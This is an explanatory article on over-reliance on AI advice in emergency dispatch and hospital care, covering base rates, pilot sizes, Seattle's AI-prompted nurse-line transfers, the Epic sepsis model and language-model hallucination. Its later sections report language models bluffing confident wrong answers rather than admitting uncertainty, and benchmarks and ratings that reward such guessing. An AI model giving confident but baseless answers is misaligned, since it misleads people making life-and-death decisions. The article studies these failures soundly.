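# Over-reliance on AI advice in life-and-death risk management

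## What AI advice is and where it enters safety decisions

Over-reliance on AI advice means following wrong advice from an AI system when evidence or skill already at hand would have shown the error. It matters most in hospitals, emergency dispatch centres, police forces and safety engineering, where people judge danger to life. AI advice is a score, alert, ranking or written recommendation from an AI system that a person or organisation may accept or reject. For example, a nurse reads a number for how likely a patient is to get worse overnight, a dispatcher sees a warning banner next to a call, or a doctor asks about two drugs and gets a three-paragraph answer. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice, and it can also lead to patients' deaths.

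### The decision chain

Several steps lie between the first report of a danger and whatever people do about it. Together they form the decision chain, and an emergency call contains all of them:

1. **Information.** A caller describes what is happening, and the centre records the voice, the number and the location.
2. **Model.** Software turns the recording into text and computes a result from it.
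3. **Advice.** The result appears on a screen, for instance as "possible cardiac arrest".
4. **Person.** The call-taker weighs the result against what the caller said and how it sounded.
5. **Sign-off.** Someone with the authority to do so, often the same call-taker, fixes the priority of the call and answers for it.
6. **Action.** An ambulance leaves, or it doesn't.

The sequence is the same in a hospital, where the information is blood pressure readings and nurses' notes and the sign-off is a doctor's order. Each step relies on what the previous step passed on. If the software drops the word "not" from a transcript, everyone later in the sequence works without it, except a person who heard the call. People also introduce errors. In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, Cottrell and Hsiung warn police managers that a badly trained call-taker who works with AI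 triage (the sorting of calls by urgency) may not only mishandle one call but also feed bad data into systems that the rest of the agency has begun to trust.

### Scores, alerts and written answers

A risk score is a number or category that states how likely a harm is in a given case: a 12% chance that this patient will need intensive care within a day, or "high risk" on a domestic violence file. It arrives at the advice step and leaves the reader to work out what 12% calls for. (Whether 12% really means 12 in 100 is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right.)

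With an alert, a manager or vendor does part of that work in advance by picking a threshold, often long before the patient arrives, and the software interrupts a person whenever the score passes it. The trigger can also be much simpler than a score. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, keyword detection on live 911 calls alerts supervisors to critical incidents so that they can listen in, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025). CISA also lists wildfire sensors that notify call-takers and can send them thermal images. Most of the time there is no alert, and people can easily take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

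Written answers come from language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These answers are used at more points in the chain than scores or alerts are. A language model can translate a caller's words at the information step, suggest a diagnosis at the advice step, and draft the report that an officer signs. A translation isn't strictly advice, because it recommends nothing, but a call-taker who doesn't speak the caller's language can't check it, and every later judgement depends on it.

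*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error in a police report drafted by Draft One, an AI tool made by Axon. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage the woman said there had been no threats. Police were testing the tool on a past case, and they caught the error because an officer compared the draft with the footage. The sentence was fluent and specific, so the error could not be detected from the text alone.

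Language models are also harder to grade than a risk score. A score for cardiac arrest has one task, so a hospital can count how often it fails. Language models are general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. These systems excel at some hard tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. AI has progressed quickly since the report appeared in February 2026, so particular failures may be out of date. A safety manager still has no single error rate to look up for a tool that answers any question.

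### Advice and automation

AI advice leaves the action to a person, while automation acts by itself. Vendors and officials describe emergency AI as advice. Intrado (2026), which supplies 911 technology, says a person must expressly authorise any real-world action an AI system proposes, from sending out a crew to closing an incident. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly describes AI as a "decision-support tool" in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Yet WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed centres now use AI to handle their non-emergency calls.

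Classifying such a call as "not an emergency" is itself a judgement about danger, and if it is wrong there may be no call-taker on the line to notice. The rule about human authorisation may still appear to be met, because the software does not send an ambulance. This is less worrying when callers dialled a non-emergency number, and so made a first judgement themselves, than when they dialled 911 and the software diverted them.

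### A worked example: 10,000 calls

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A dispatch centre takes 10,000 emergency calls, and 100 of them are life-threatening. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous, is therefore 1%. An AI tool flags 90% of the life-threatening calls and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Life-threatening | Not life-threatening | Total |
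|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| No alert | 10 (misses) | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A miss is a dangerous case treated as safe. A false alarm is a safe case treated as dangerous. Of the 585 alerts only 90 are right, about 15%, which can come as a surprise from a tool that "catches 90%". The reason is that safe calls outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the big group produces more alerts than a high success rate on the small one:

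(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The share of alerts that are correct depends on the base rate. If 1,000 of the calls had been life-threatening, the same tool would have given 900 correct alerts and 450 false alarms, so two in three alerts would have been correct. If a vendor measured this share on a ward full of very sick patients, the figure therefore does not apply to a general ward.

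When the tool raises no alert, it is right that there is no danger 9,405 times out of 9,415, or about 99.9%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because declaring every call safe without any tool would be right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The tool classifies about 95% of the calls correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would score 99% while missing all 100 people in danger.

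Still, the tool is useful. A call it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 940 chance of being life-threatening, compared with 1 in 100 for all calls. A centre that carefully rechecks the 585 flagged calls will review 90 of the 100 life-threatening ones. It could catch more by lowering the threshold for an alert. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95 of the dangerous calls but wrongly flags 10% of the others. That catches five more dangerous calls and adds 495 false alarms. This is a good trade if a false alarm takes a minute of listening, but it may be a terrible one if a false alarm ties up an ambulance that somebody else needs.

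In one of the ten calls that the tool misses, the caller complains of indigestion but is gasping between words. The call-taker hears the gasping but sees no alert and files the call as routine, which is over-reliance. If the caller had sounded well and mentioned nothing alarming, the call would still have been missed, but not through over-reliance, because the call-taker would have had no sign of the error. Over-reliance can also follow an alert, as when the centre sends a crew even though the caller has just explained that the alarm in the background is a test.

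In the example, a call-taker who dismisses one of the 90 correct alerts after a morning of false alarms is under-relying on the AI. The habit is understandable, since 85% of alerts are wrong. Over-reliance requires that the person could have known better, but any rejection of correct advice counts as under-reliance, so raw counts of the two are not directly comparable.

### When nobody departs from the advice

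Suppose the call-taker follows the tool's advice on all 10,000 calls. The centre then has the same ten misses and 495 false alarms as the tool would have alone. A person still signs off on every call, but the tool's output determines every decision, whatever the official procedure.

But a high agreement rate doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong. On the calls without an alert, a perfect call-taker would agree with the tool 9,405 times out of 9,415, while one who had stopped listening and just followed the tool would agree all 9,415 times. Those rates are 99.9% and 100%, a difference too small for a manager to notice on a dashboard. To tell the two call-takers apart, the centre has to find the cases where the tool was wrong and check what the call-taker did. One reason to expect call-takers to miss the tool's errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead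 of looking for evidence oneself.

A label assigned earlier in a process can determine the outcome even when no AI is involved. Cottrell and Hsiung cite the criminologist Hal Pepinsky, who studied how patrol officers decided whether to report an offence. The dispatcher's label was formally only information for the officer, but the chance that the officer would report an offence was practically zero if the dispatcher had named none, or had sent the officer to check on a victimless or merely attempted one. This is probably partly because many calls without a named offence involved no offence. But the officers could look for themselves at the scene, and a rate near zero leaves very little room for cases where they found something that the dispatcher had not.

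### How widely organisations use these tools

Estimates of AI use in 911 centres depend heavily on what a survey counts as use. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports a December 2026 poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, with the headline result that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. That figure includes centres that are still comparing products as well as those running software on live calls. Respondents would first hand AI the routine tasks of transcription, translation and handling non-emergency calls.

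Other surveys measure AI use differently. Intrado reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, a figure that counts people rather than centres. In PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), a software vendor's survey of 1,975 people in police, prison, dispatch, fire and ambulance work, 22.8% said they had used AI to support operations. In Police1's *Artificial intelligence has arrived*, a survey of 758 readers of that police news site, 40% said their agency was experimenting with AI and 23% said it had built AI into its workflows. Readers who choose to answer a survey about AI may well be keener on it than their colleagues.

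Only some of this use involves judging danger. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports a survey of emergency centres in which a quarter of those that had already adopted AI used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Demand for triage is much higher, with 49% of respondents saying it would most lighten the workload. Officials encourage this demand. NTIA, in a paper based on 14 interviews and four site visits, lists triage alongside transcription and translation among tools it considers essential and ready to deploy.

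In health care, AI use is broader and closer to the clinical decision. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by Doximity, a company that sells software to doctors, in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily. This includes use for paperwork, literature searches and clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* reports a smaller survey of 202 US health professionals, which the manufacturer Philips ran between February and April 2026. In that survey, 52% said they use AI to transcribe notes, 45% to suggest diagnoses from symptoms and 44% to spot dangerous drug combinations. About 27% said AI had helped them find or prevent a potential medical error at least three times in three months. That figure is self-reported and comes from a vendor's survey, but any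 count of AI's errors has to be weighed against benefits of this kind.

Adoption figures for whole institutions vary even more. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of 120 US health systems use at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59% in 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* gives a 2024 figure of 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals, but this counts only generative AI (the kind that writes text) inside the electronic patient record. TechTarget's *Does private equity ownership impact hospital AI adoption?* describes a study of clinical and operational AI in 2024, which found adoption rates of 34% among non-profit hospitals and 8.6% among for-profit hospitals without private equity owners.

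Institutional figures also leave out the AI tools that staff use on their own. In the Philips survey, 72% of the professionals said they turn to personal AI tools when the ones their employer provides fall short. Tools that the hospital did not introduce are therefore also part of how decisions are made.

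## Why organisations adopt AI advice before it is proven

Proving that AI advice saves lives requires comparing similar cases with and without it, and following them long enough to see who came to harm. Organisations often sign a contract without such a comparison. Instead, they have a backlog of unanswered calls, a neighbouring organisation that has already bought the tool, a mayor or chief executive with an AI plan, and a vendor with encouraging figures. These are all reasonable to consider, but they support buying a bad tool about as strongly as a good one, because none of them depends much on whether the advice is right.

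### Staff shortages and quick savings

Many dispatch centres can't find enough people. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that the director of Lake County 911, which takes calls for 44 police, fire and ambulance agencies, says it is hard to get anyone to apply. AVA, an automated voice assistant made by Aurelian, answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls there in six months. In Snohomish County, near Seattle, non-emergency calls rose by 90% in five years, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. The people who answered those calls also answered 911. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that callers waited 10 to 15 minutes on the non-emergency line before AVA took it over.

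Managers can count savings like these from the first week, in calls answered, minutes waited and overtime not paid. The software's wrong judgements are much harder to detect. If it treats a call as routine and the caller dies two days later, a hospital or coroner records the death, and nobody at the dispatch centre connects it with the call unless somebody looks for a link. After six months, a manager who reviews the figures honestly will see a benefit but no record of harm, which may mean that the tool did no harm or that nobody measured it.

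A shortage also makes testing harder, since a centre with too few call-takers has nobody to spare for checking old calls against hospital records, though Lake County does have a staff member who checks AVA's work. Success at easy work can also lead a centre to try a vendor's tools on harder work. Snohomish County was pleased enough with AVA that it began piloting CORA, an Aurelian tool that prompts dispatchers during real 911 calls. AVA's record with noise complaints is useful evidence of Aurelian's reliability as a supplier, but very weak evidence of how CORA will perform when a caller can't breathe.

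### Copying the neighbours

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because they imitate each other under uncertainty. When managers don't understand a technology well, or can't say exactly what success would look like, they copy a peer that seems successful. Copying takes few resources and is easy to defend if things go wrong, because others did the same.

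Emergency dispatch is one example. Aurelian's chief executive told KIRO 7 that about 40% of departments in Washington state use AVA. Officials in KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) put the share of emergency centres using any Aurelian product at about 35%. Fire chiefs elsewhere notice such numbers. In the newsletter *tri cities put ai on their fire dispatch*, Grand, an Oregon battalion chief, predicts the regional shift will be over within two years. He warns that chiefs who ignore it "will get whatever the vendor sells the slowest mover in their region", but admits he doesn't yet know what the right policy is.

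A long list of customers is good evidence for a tool only if they judged it independently. It would be strong evidence if twenty call centres had each tested the tool on their own calls and kept it. But if nineteen bought it because the first one had, they add almost nothing to what the first one knew, and an outsider can't tell this from the list. Imitation can still help late buyers, who may learn from early buyers' mistakes, but only if the early buyers recorded them.

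### Mandates and vendor claims

DiMaggio and Powell also described pressure from governments and other bodies on which an organisation depends. The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* says that the city's technology department "will scale AI use Citywide by 2026". The plan also includes bias audits and measures of user satisfaction, but officials can meet the scaling goal by deploying tools, and a department that spends a year on evaluation looks late. The Urbanist counted 42 AI pilots in the city, 24 of them still running. The 42 already included a Fire Department test of software from the Danish company Corti, so the goal can't be why the city first tried Corti, though it may make such a tool harder to drop.

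Vendors give managers reasons they can use in a budget request. In a November 2021 press release, Corti said its software would help Seattle's dispatchers save more lives, pointed to chronic understaffing, and cited a "double-digit" improvement in call processing. Faster processing may well save lives, but that claim needs its own evidence.

A buyer can't easily check either claim. The vendor's accuracy figures usually come from somewhere with a different base rate. To measure misses on its own calls, a dispatch centre has to know which callers turned out to be seriously ill, and hospitals hold that information. More than four years after the press release, Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) announced a system that links the city's 911 dispatch records with medical outcomes.

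### What a trouble-free pilot can show

Organisations usually compromise by piloting the tool for a few months and keeping it if nothing goes badly wrong. This proves much less about rare failures than most people expect, because a failure that happens once every several years probably won't happen during a pilot that short.

Suppose the tool fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

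(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a system has no failures in n cases, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The problem is worse when the base rate is low, because n includes only the cases in which the failure could have happened. In the previous section's imaginary dispatch centre, only 100 calls were life-threatening, so n is 100. Even if a tool caught all of them, the centre would know only that its miss rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the centre would need 3,000 life-threatening calls, which at a base rate of 1% means 300,000 calls in all.

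Deaths are rarer than missed emergencies, so a small pilot can fail to reveal that a tool is dangerous. Suppose a tool diverts callers from ambulances to telephone advice, and one diverted caller in 2,000 dies because of it. A pilot with 500 diverted callers has a 78% chance of seeing no such death. That result would also be compatible with a death rate as high as about 1 in 167, twelve times the true rate. If a city then diverted 10,000 callers a year, the tool would cause about five deaths annually despite having passed its pilot.

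One death during the pilot wouldn't show whether the tool raises the death rate, since some callers die whatever the dispatcher does. The city would have to compare death rates with and without the tool. If the tool doubled the death rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 callers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard.

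Short pilots are good at finding frequent faults. A failure that happens in 1 case in 20 will almost certainly show up within a hundred cases. Pilots can also measure events that are more common than death, such as how often a nurse has to send a diverted caller back for an ambulance. But somebody has to check what happened to each person, because a case that nobody followed up doesn't count towards the sample size, however smoothly it seemed to go.

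### Seattle's 911 calls

Seattle's use of Corti shows most of these pressures. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, an investigation for The Seattle Times, traces it to 2019, when the Fire Department signed an agreement giving Corti recorded 911 calls to train its software. The department first used the AI to check completed calls. This was modest and rather sensible, since staff could review only a small percentage themselves and a mistake by the software couldn't delay an ambulance.

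In the same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department about going further. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), she knew of research showing that AI could worsen racial and gender bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan for telling the public, but the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that she named accents and disabilities in her memo among the possible sources of bias. This is a practical worry for software that works from a caller's speech. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* reports that the equity reviews she proposed were apparently never finished, but it is a weak source because it is a summary made partly with AI tools.

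In 2022 the Seattle Fire Department began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas, run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the line by saying "we only have so many units to go out the door". But *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department also changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards, and that the city stopped tracking those waits.

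That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line, although she called 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit, which AMR settled in 2026. The AI played no part because the live prompts didn't exist yet. Her case shows how little the city could learn when a call sent to the nurse line went wrong. A council member pointed out that nobody at the city can know whether her wait was an aberration, and Scoggins replied that callers like her "are now out of our system".

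The department added AI to this arrangement in December 2023. Corti's software now processes every 911 medical call live, and when it classes a call as suitable for the nurse line, it suggests the transfer on the dispatcher's screen. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% rise in transfers, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. The department had also hoped that dispatchers would become more consistent with each other in using the nurse line, but Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that they hadn't. He nevertheless said that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

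A year later, in May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. It was paying Corti about $260,000 a year. It had not told callers about the AI, and the city had not assessed the system under its surveillance ordinance. The department had also given tours and demonstrations to visitors from Dallas, Alaska, Taiwan and the US Coast Guard, who presumably saw a favourable example of the system but no outcome data.

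The city says that dispatchers decide. They may ignore the prompts without penalty, and both Scoggins and Corti say that a person always makes the final judgement. The continuing differences between dispatchers suggest that they aren't simply obeying the screen. But if Sayre was right that the prompts drove up transfers, they changed decisions about a large number of callers, and somebody needs to know whether the new decisions were better. A 32% rise could mean that dispatchers had been sending ambulances to people who didn't need them, or that they now transfer people who do, and the transfer count would be the same in either case.

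The department also expanded the programme in steps that each looked small beside the previous one, so it never faced one large decision that would have forced a review. It moved from sharing recordings to checking finished calls, then to prompts on low-level cases, with serious cases next. The University of Washington is now evaluating the programme, but by November 2026 outside experts were calling for the city to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete.

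### The Copenhagen trial

Corti's software has also been tested far better than most dispatch tools, though for a different job, recognising cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre. In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient's chances fall with every minute before someone starts chest compressions, so a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can save a life by talking the caller through them. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one model turns the call into text, a classifier predicts from the text whether it is a cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher gets no explanation.

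Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed about 169,000 calls and flagged 5,242 of them as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly split the flagged calls into one group where the dispatcher saw an alert and another where the dispatcher worked as usual without one. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* reports that the main outcome was how often dispatchers recognised the arrests that doctors later confirmed.

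| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these counts puts the true effect somewhere between 2 points worse and 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to tell.

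When the researchers compared the software with unaided dispatchers, the software detected 85% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. A buyer who saw only those two numbers would have expected a clear gain. But dispatchers were already recognising many of the arrests that the software flagged, so the alerts could add only about one in ten. About seven in eight flagged calls were not cardiac arrests, which gave dispatchers a reason to doubt the alerts. Copenhagen therefore couldn't tell from the software's accuracy on recorded calls what would happen when people used it.

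Sayre, Seattle's medical director, co-authored the trial, so he knew this almost three years before the live prompts began. The trial is not direct evidence for or against those prompts, because they do a different task. A cardiac arrest alert leads the dispatcher to treat a call as more urgent, so a wrong one usually wastes some time and perhaps an ambulance trip. A nurse-line prompt leads the dispatcher to treat a call as less urgent, so a wrong one can leave a sick person waiting at home. Seattle therefore went live with prompts whose errors are more dangerous, on a route where the city had stopped measuring waits.

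### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, while there was little independent evidence of how well it worked. The score came from Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals. It updated every 15 minutes from data already in the record, and hospitals that ran Epic's software could switch it on without finding a new supplier.

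Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are meant to tune the model before they use it. That is a reasonable objection to one hospital's figures, but it also implies that hospitals can't expect the advertised accuracy without tuning.

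Epic reworked its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model had an AUROC of about 0.87 when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted. This fell to 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were used, and to around 0.5 when only scores from before clinicians had begun to act on their own suspicion were used. Part of the model's apparent accuracy came from picking up doctors' own orders, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis. These results describe the original version, so a hospital with the newer one still has to run its own check.

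Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), however, found a benefit when they randomised 598 emergency patients in Cleveland so that doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic alerts for only some of them. With the alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The trial was small and tested the alerts combined with a response from both a pharmacist and a doctor. It is still better evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure, and many people had by then dismissed the model. The hospitals that adopted it early weren't necessarily wrong to do so, but they had no way of knowing whether it would help patients.

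### When waiting costs lives

Delaying a useful tool can also kill people, and those deaths are at least as hard to see as the ones a bad tool causes. Suppose call-takers at the imaginary dispatch centre miss 20 of every 100 life-threatening calls without the tool and would miss 15 with it. If the centre waits until it has watched 300,000 calls, it will miss 150 dangerous calls that the tool would have caught. If the tool instead distracts the call-takers, so that they miss 25 of every 100, switching it on at once will lead them to miss an extra 150 over the same period. Whether the centre should wait depends on which outcome is more likely and how soon it would notice that it had guessed wrong.

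The case for adopting AI advice quickly is strongest where existing judgement is poor or absent. How often people err varies a lot with the task, but an unanswered call gets no human judgement at all. In the Kitsap County demonstration, the voice assistant AVA immediately answered a caller who was following a suspected drunk driver and passed the possible emergency to a dispatcher. An assistant used this way only has to do better than leaving the phone ringing, so requiring a large trial first would be hard to justify. Quick adoption is much harder to defend in a centre where experienced dispatchers answer within seconds and the tool mainly changes what they decide.

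Good evidence for early use needn't take years. An organisation can run the tool on its own cases without showing staff the output, then compare that output with staff decisions and patient outcomes. This puts no patient at risk and reveals common faults within weeks. If the tool would only add help, as a cardiac arrest alert does, a decent test result and a tolerable number of false alarms seem enough to begin. A tool that takes help away should meet a stricter standard. It should have evidence from cases like those it will handle, broken down by accent and language if it works from speech, and there should be a quick way to get patients an ambulance when it is wrong.

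Any test of that size will miss rare deaths, so the organisation also has to collect outcomes from the first day of live use and decide in advance what would make it stop. If it can show the advice in a randomly chosen half of cases, as Copenhagen did, early use will produce the missing proof. Seattle could do this fairly easily if its new link between dispatch and medical records covers the callers who go to the nurse line. It would switch the prompts off for a random half of calls and count how many transferred callers in each group needed a hospital within a day.

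## Why AI advice sounds more certain than it is

Until an organisation has followed up enough of its own cases, its staff judge AI advice partly by how sure it sounds. This works tolerably well with a colleague, who often hesitates when she is guessing, but badly with a language model, which produces well-founded and baseless answers by the same process and usually in the same tone.

### How a fluent answer arises

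A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, then picks one. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a rare drug for a small child, the model might give "15 mg" a probability of 40% and "10 mg" 30%, and spread the rest over other doses. If it picks "15 mg", the nurse reads a sentence stating only that dose, with no sign that the model gave the other doses a combined probability of 60%.

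Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of existing text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns grammar, spelling and the style of a medical handbook very well because their patterns recur so often, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from text that contains it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that gaps in this kind of knowledge lead to plausible false statements, or "hallucinations", even when every sentence in the training text is true.

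"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. A model that wrote only true statements could also sort them, because it would give true statements a high probability and false ones almost none. So if the training text doesn't contain enough to tell a real birthday from 364 wrong ones, a model that answers anyway must get some wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing altogether. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times. Later training can lower the error rate for birthdays.

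Much of what an emergency service needs to know, such as a local transfer protocol or the meaning of an abbreviation in a crew's notes, is obscure like a person's birthday rather than widely known like a country's capital. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know" or asked for context. The same process can produce a nonexistent drug interaction or football match. Letting the model search a trusted document reduces such errors, but the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

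### What human ratings reward

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly by having people compare answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. A rater who can't check a drug dose may still prefer the answer that states it firmly, and the training then rewards firmness even if the dose is wrong.

The evidence for this last step is partly indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that users tend to rate answers that match their expectations above factually accurate ones. That finding concerns agreeable content more than confident wording. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a result for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning, the stage that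 trains a model by reward.

Okumura's experiment shows how much the caution in an answer can depend on the request. He wrote six business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence was too weak to show that one caused the other. He gave them to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), sometimes as an academic question and sometimes as a request for practical advice. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of answers to the academic version warned that the evidence didn't establish a cause, compared with 7% to 18% of answers to the practical version.

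When Okumura followed the practical answers with a request to reconsider the causal relationships, the warnings reappeared in 71% to 100% of cases. A safety manager can copy this easily by asking, after any recommendation, whether the evidence supports it. But every scenario in the experiment had weak evidence, so we can't tell whether the second question helps a model distinguish weak evidence from strong or just makes it add caveats to everything. The experiment also comes from a single-author working paper about business decisions, so its percentages shouldn't be read as rates for medical advice.

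### Why guessing pays

Developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests reward bluffing the way school exams do. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing raises its expected score even when it has only a 1% chance of being right.

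Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75, so that an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) With a confidence of 0.6, answering used to earn 0.6 on average. It now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to decline.

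Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the research, shows the effect on rankings by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the scoring rules to its figures.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
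|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

A buyer who looks only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, which gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Newer models did better but still guessed too often. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran the same test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in each question how many points declining to answer was worth. All four models scored above zero when a wrong answer lost 1 point, but below zero when it lost 3 or 9. At those penalties, a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

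The researchers also tried having the model generate two answers and decline to respond if they disagreed. On the ordinary questions, this safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a penalty of 1 it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out.

This argument explains well why guessing survives, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from test scores. To measure that, developers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming the field's shared tests is fairly comfortable for a developer, though that doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct.

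In an emergency, "I don't know" doesn't always score zero. It may lose a point if the caller has nobody else to ask. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, answering is then better than declining whenever confidence is above 0.5, because the expected score at 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, the same as for declining. A ward that can telephone a pharmacist should set a stricter threshold for the same question.

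### Measuring calibration

Stated confidence is useful for life-and-death decisions only if it is calibrated. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. If it had given all 100 at 70% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated but still have got the same 30 wrong.

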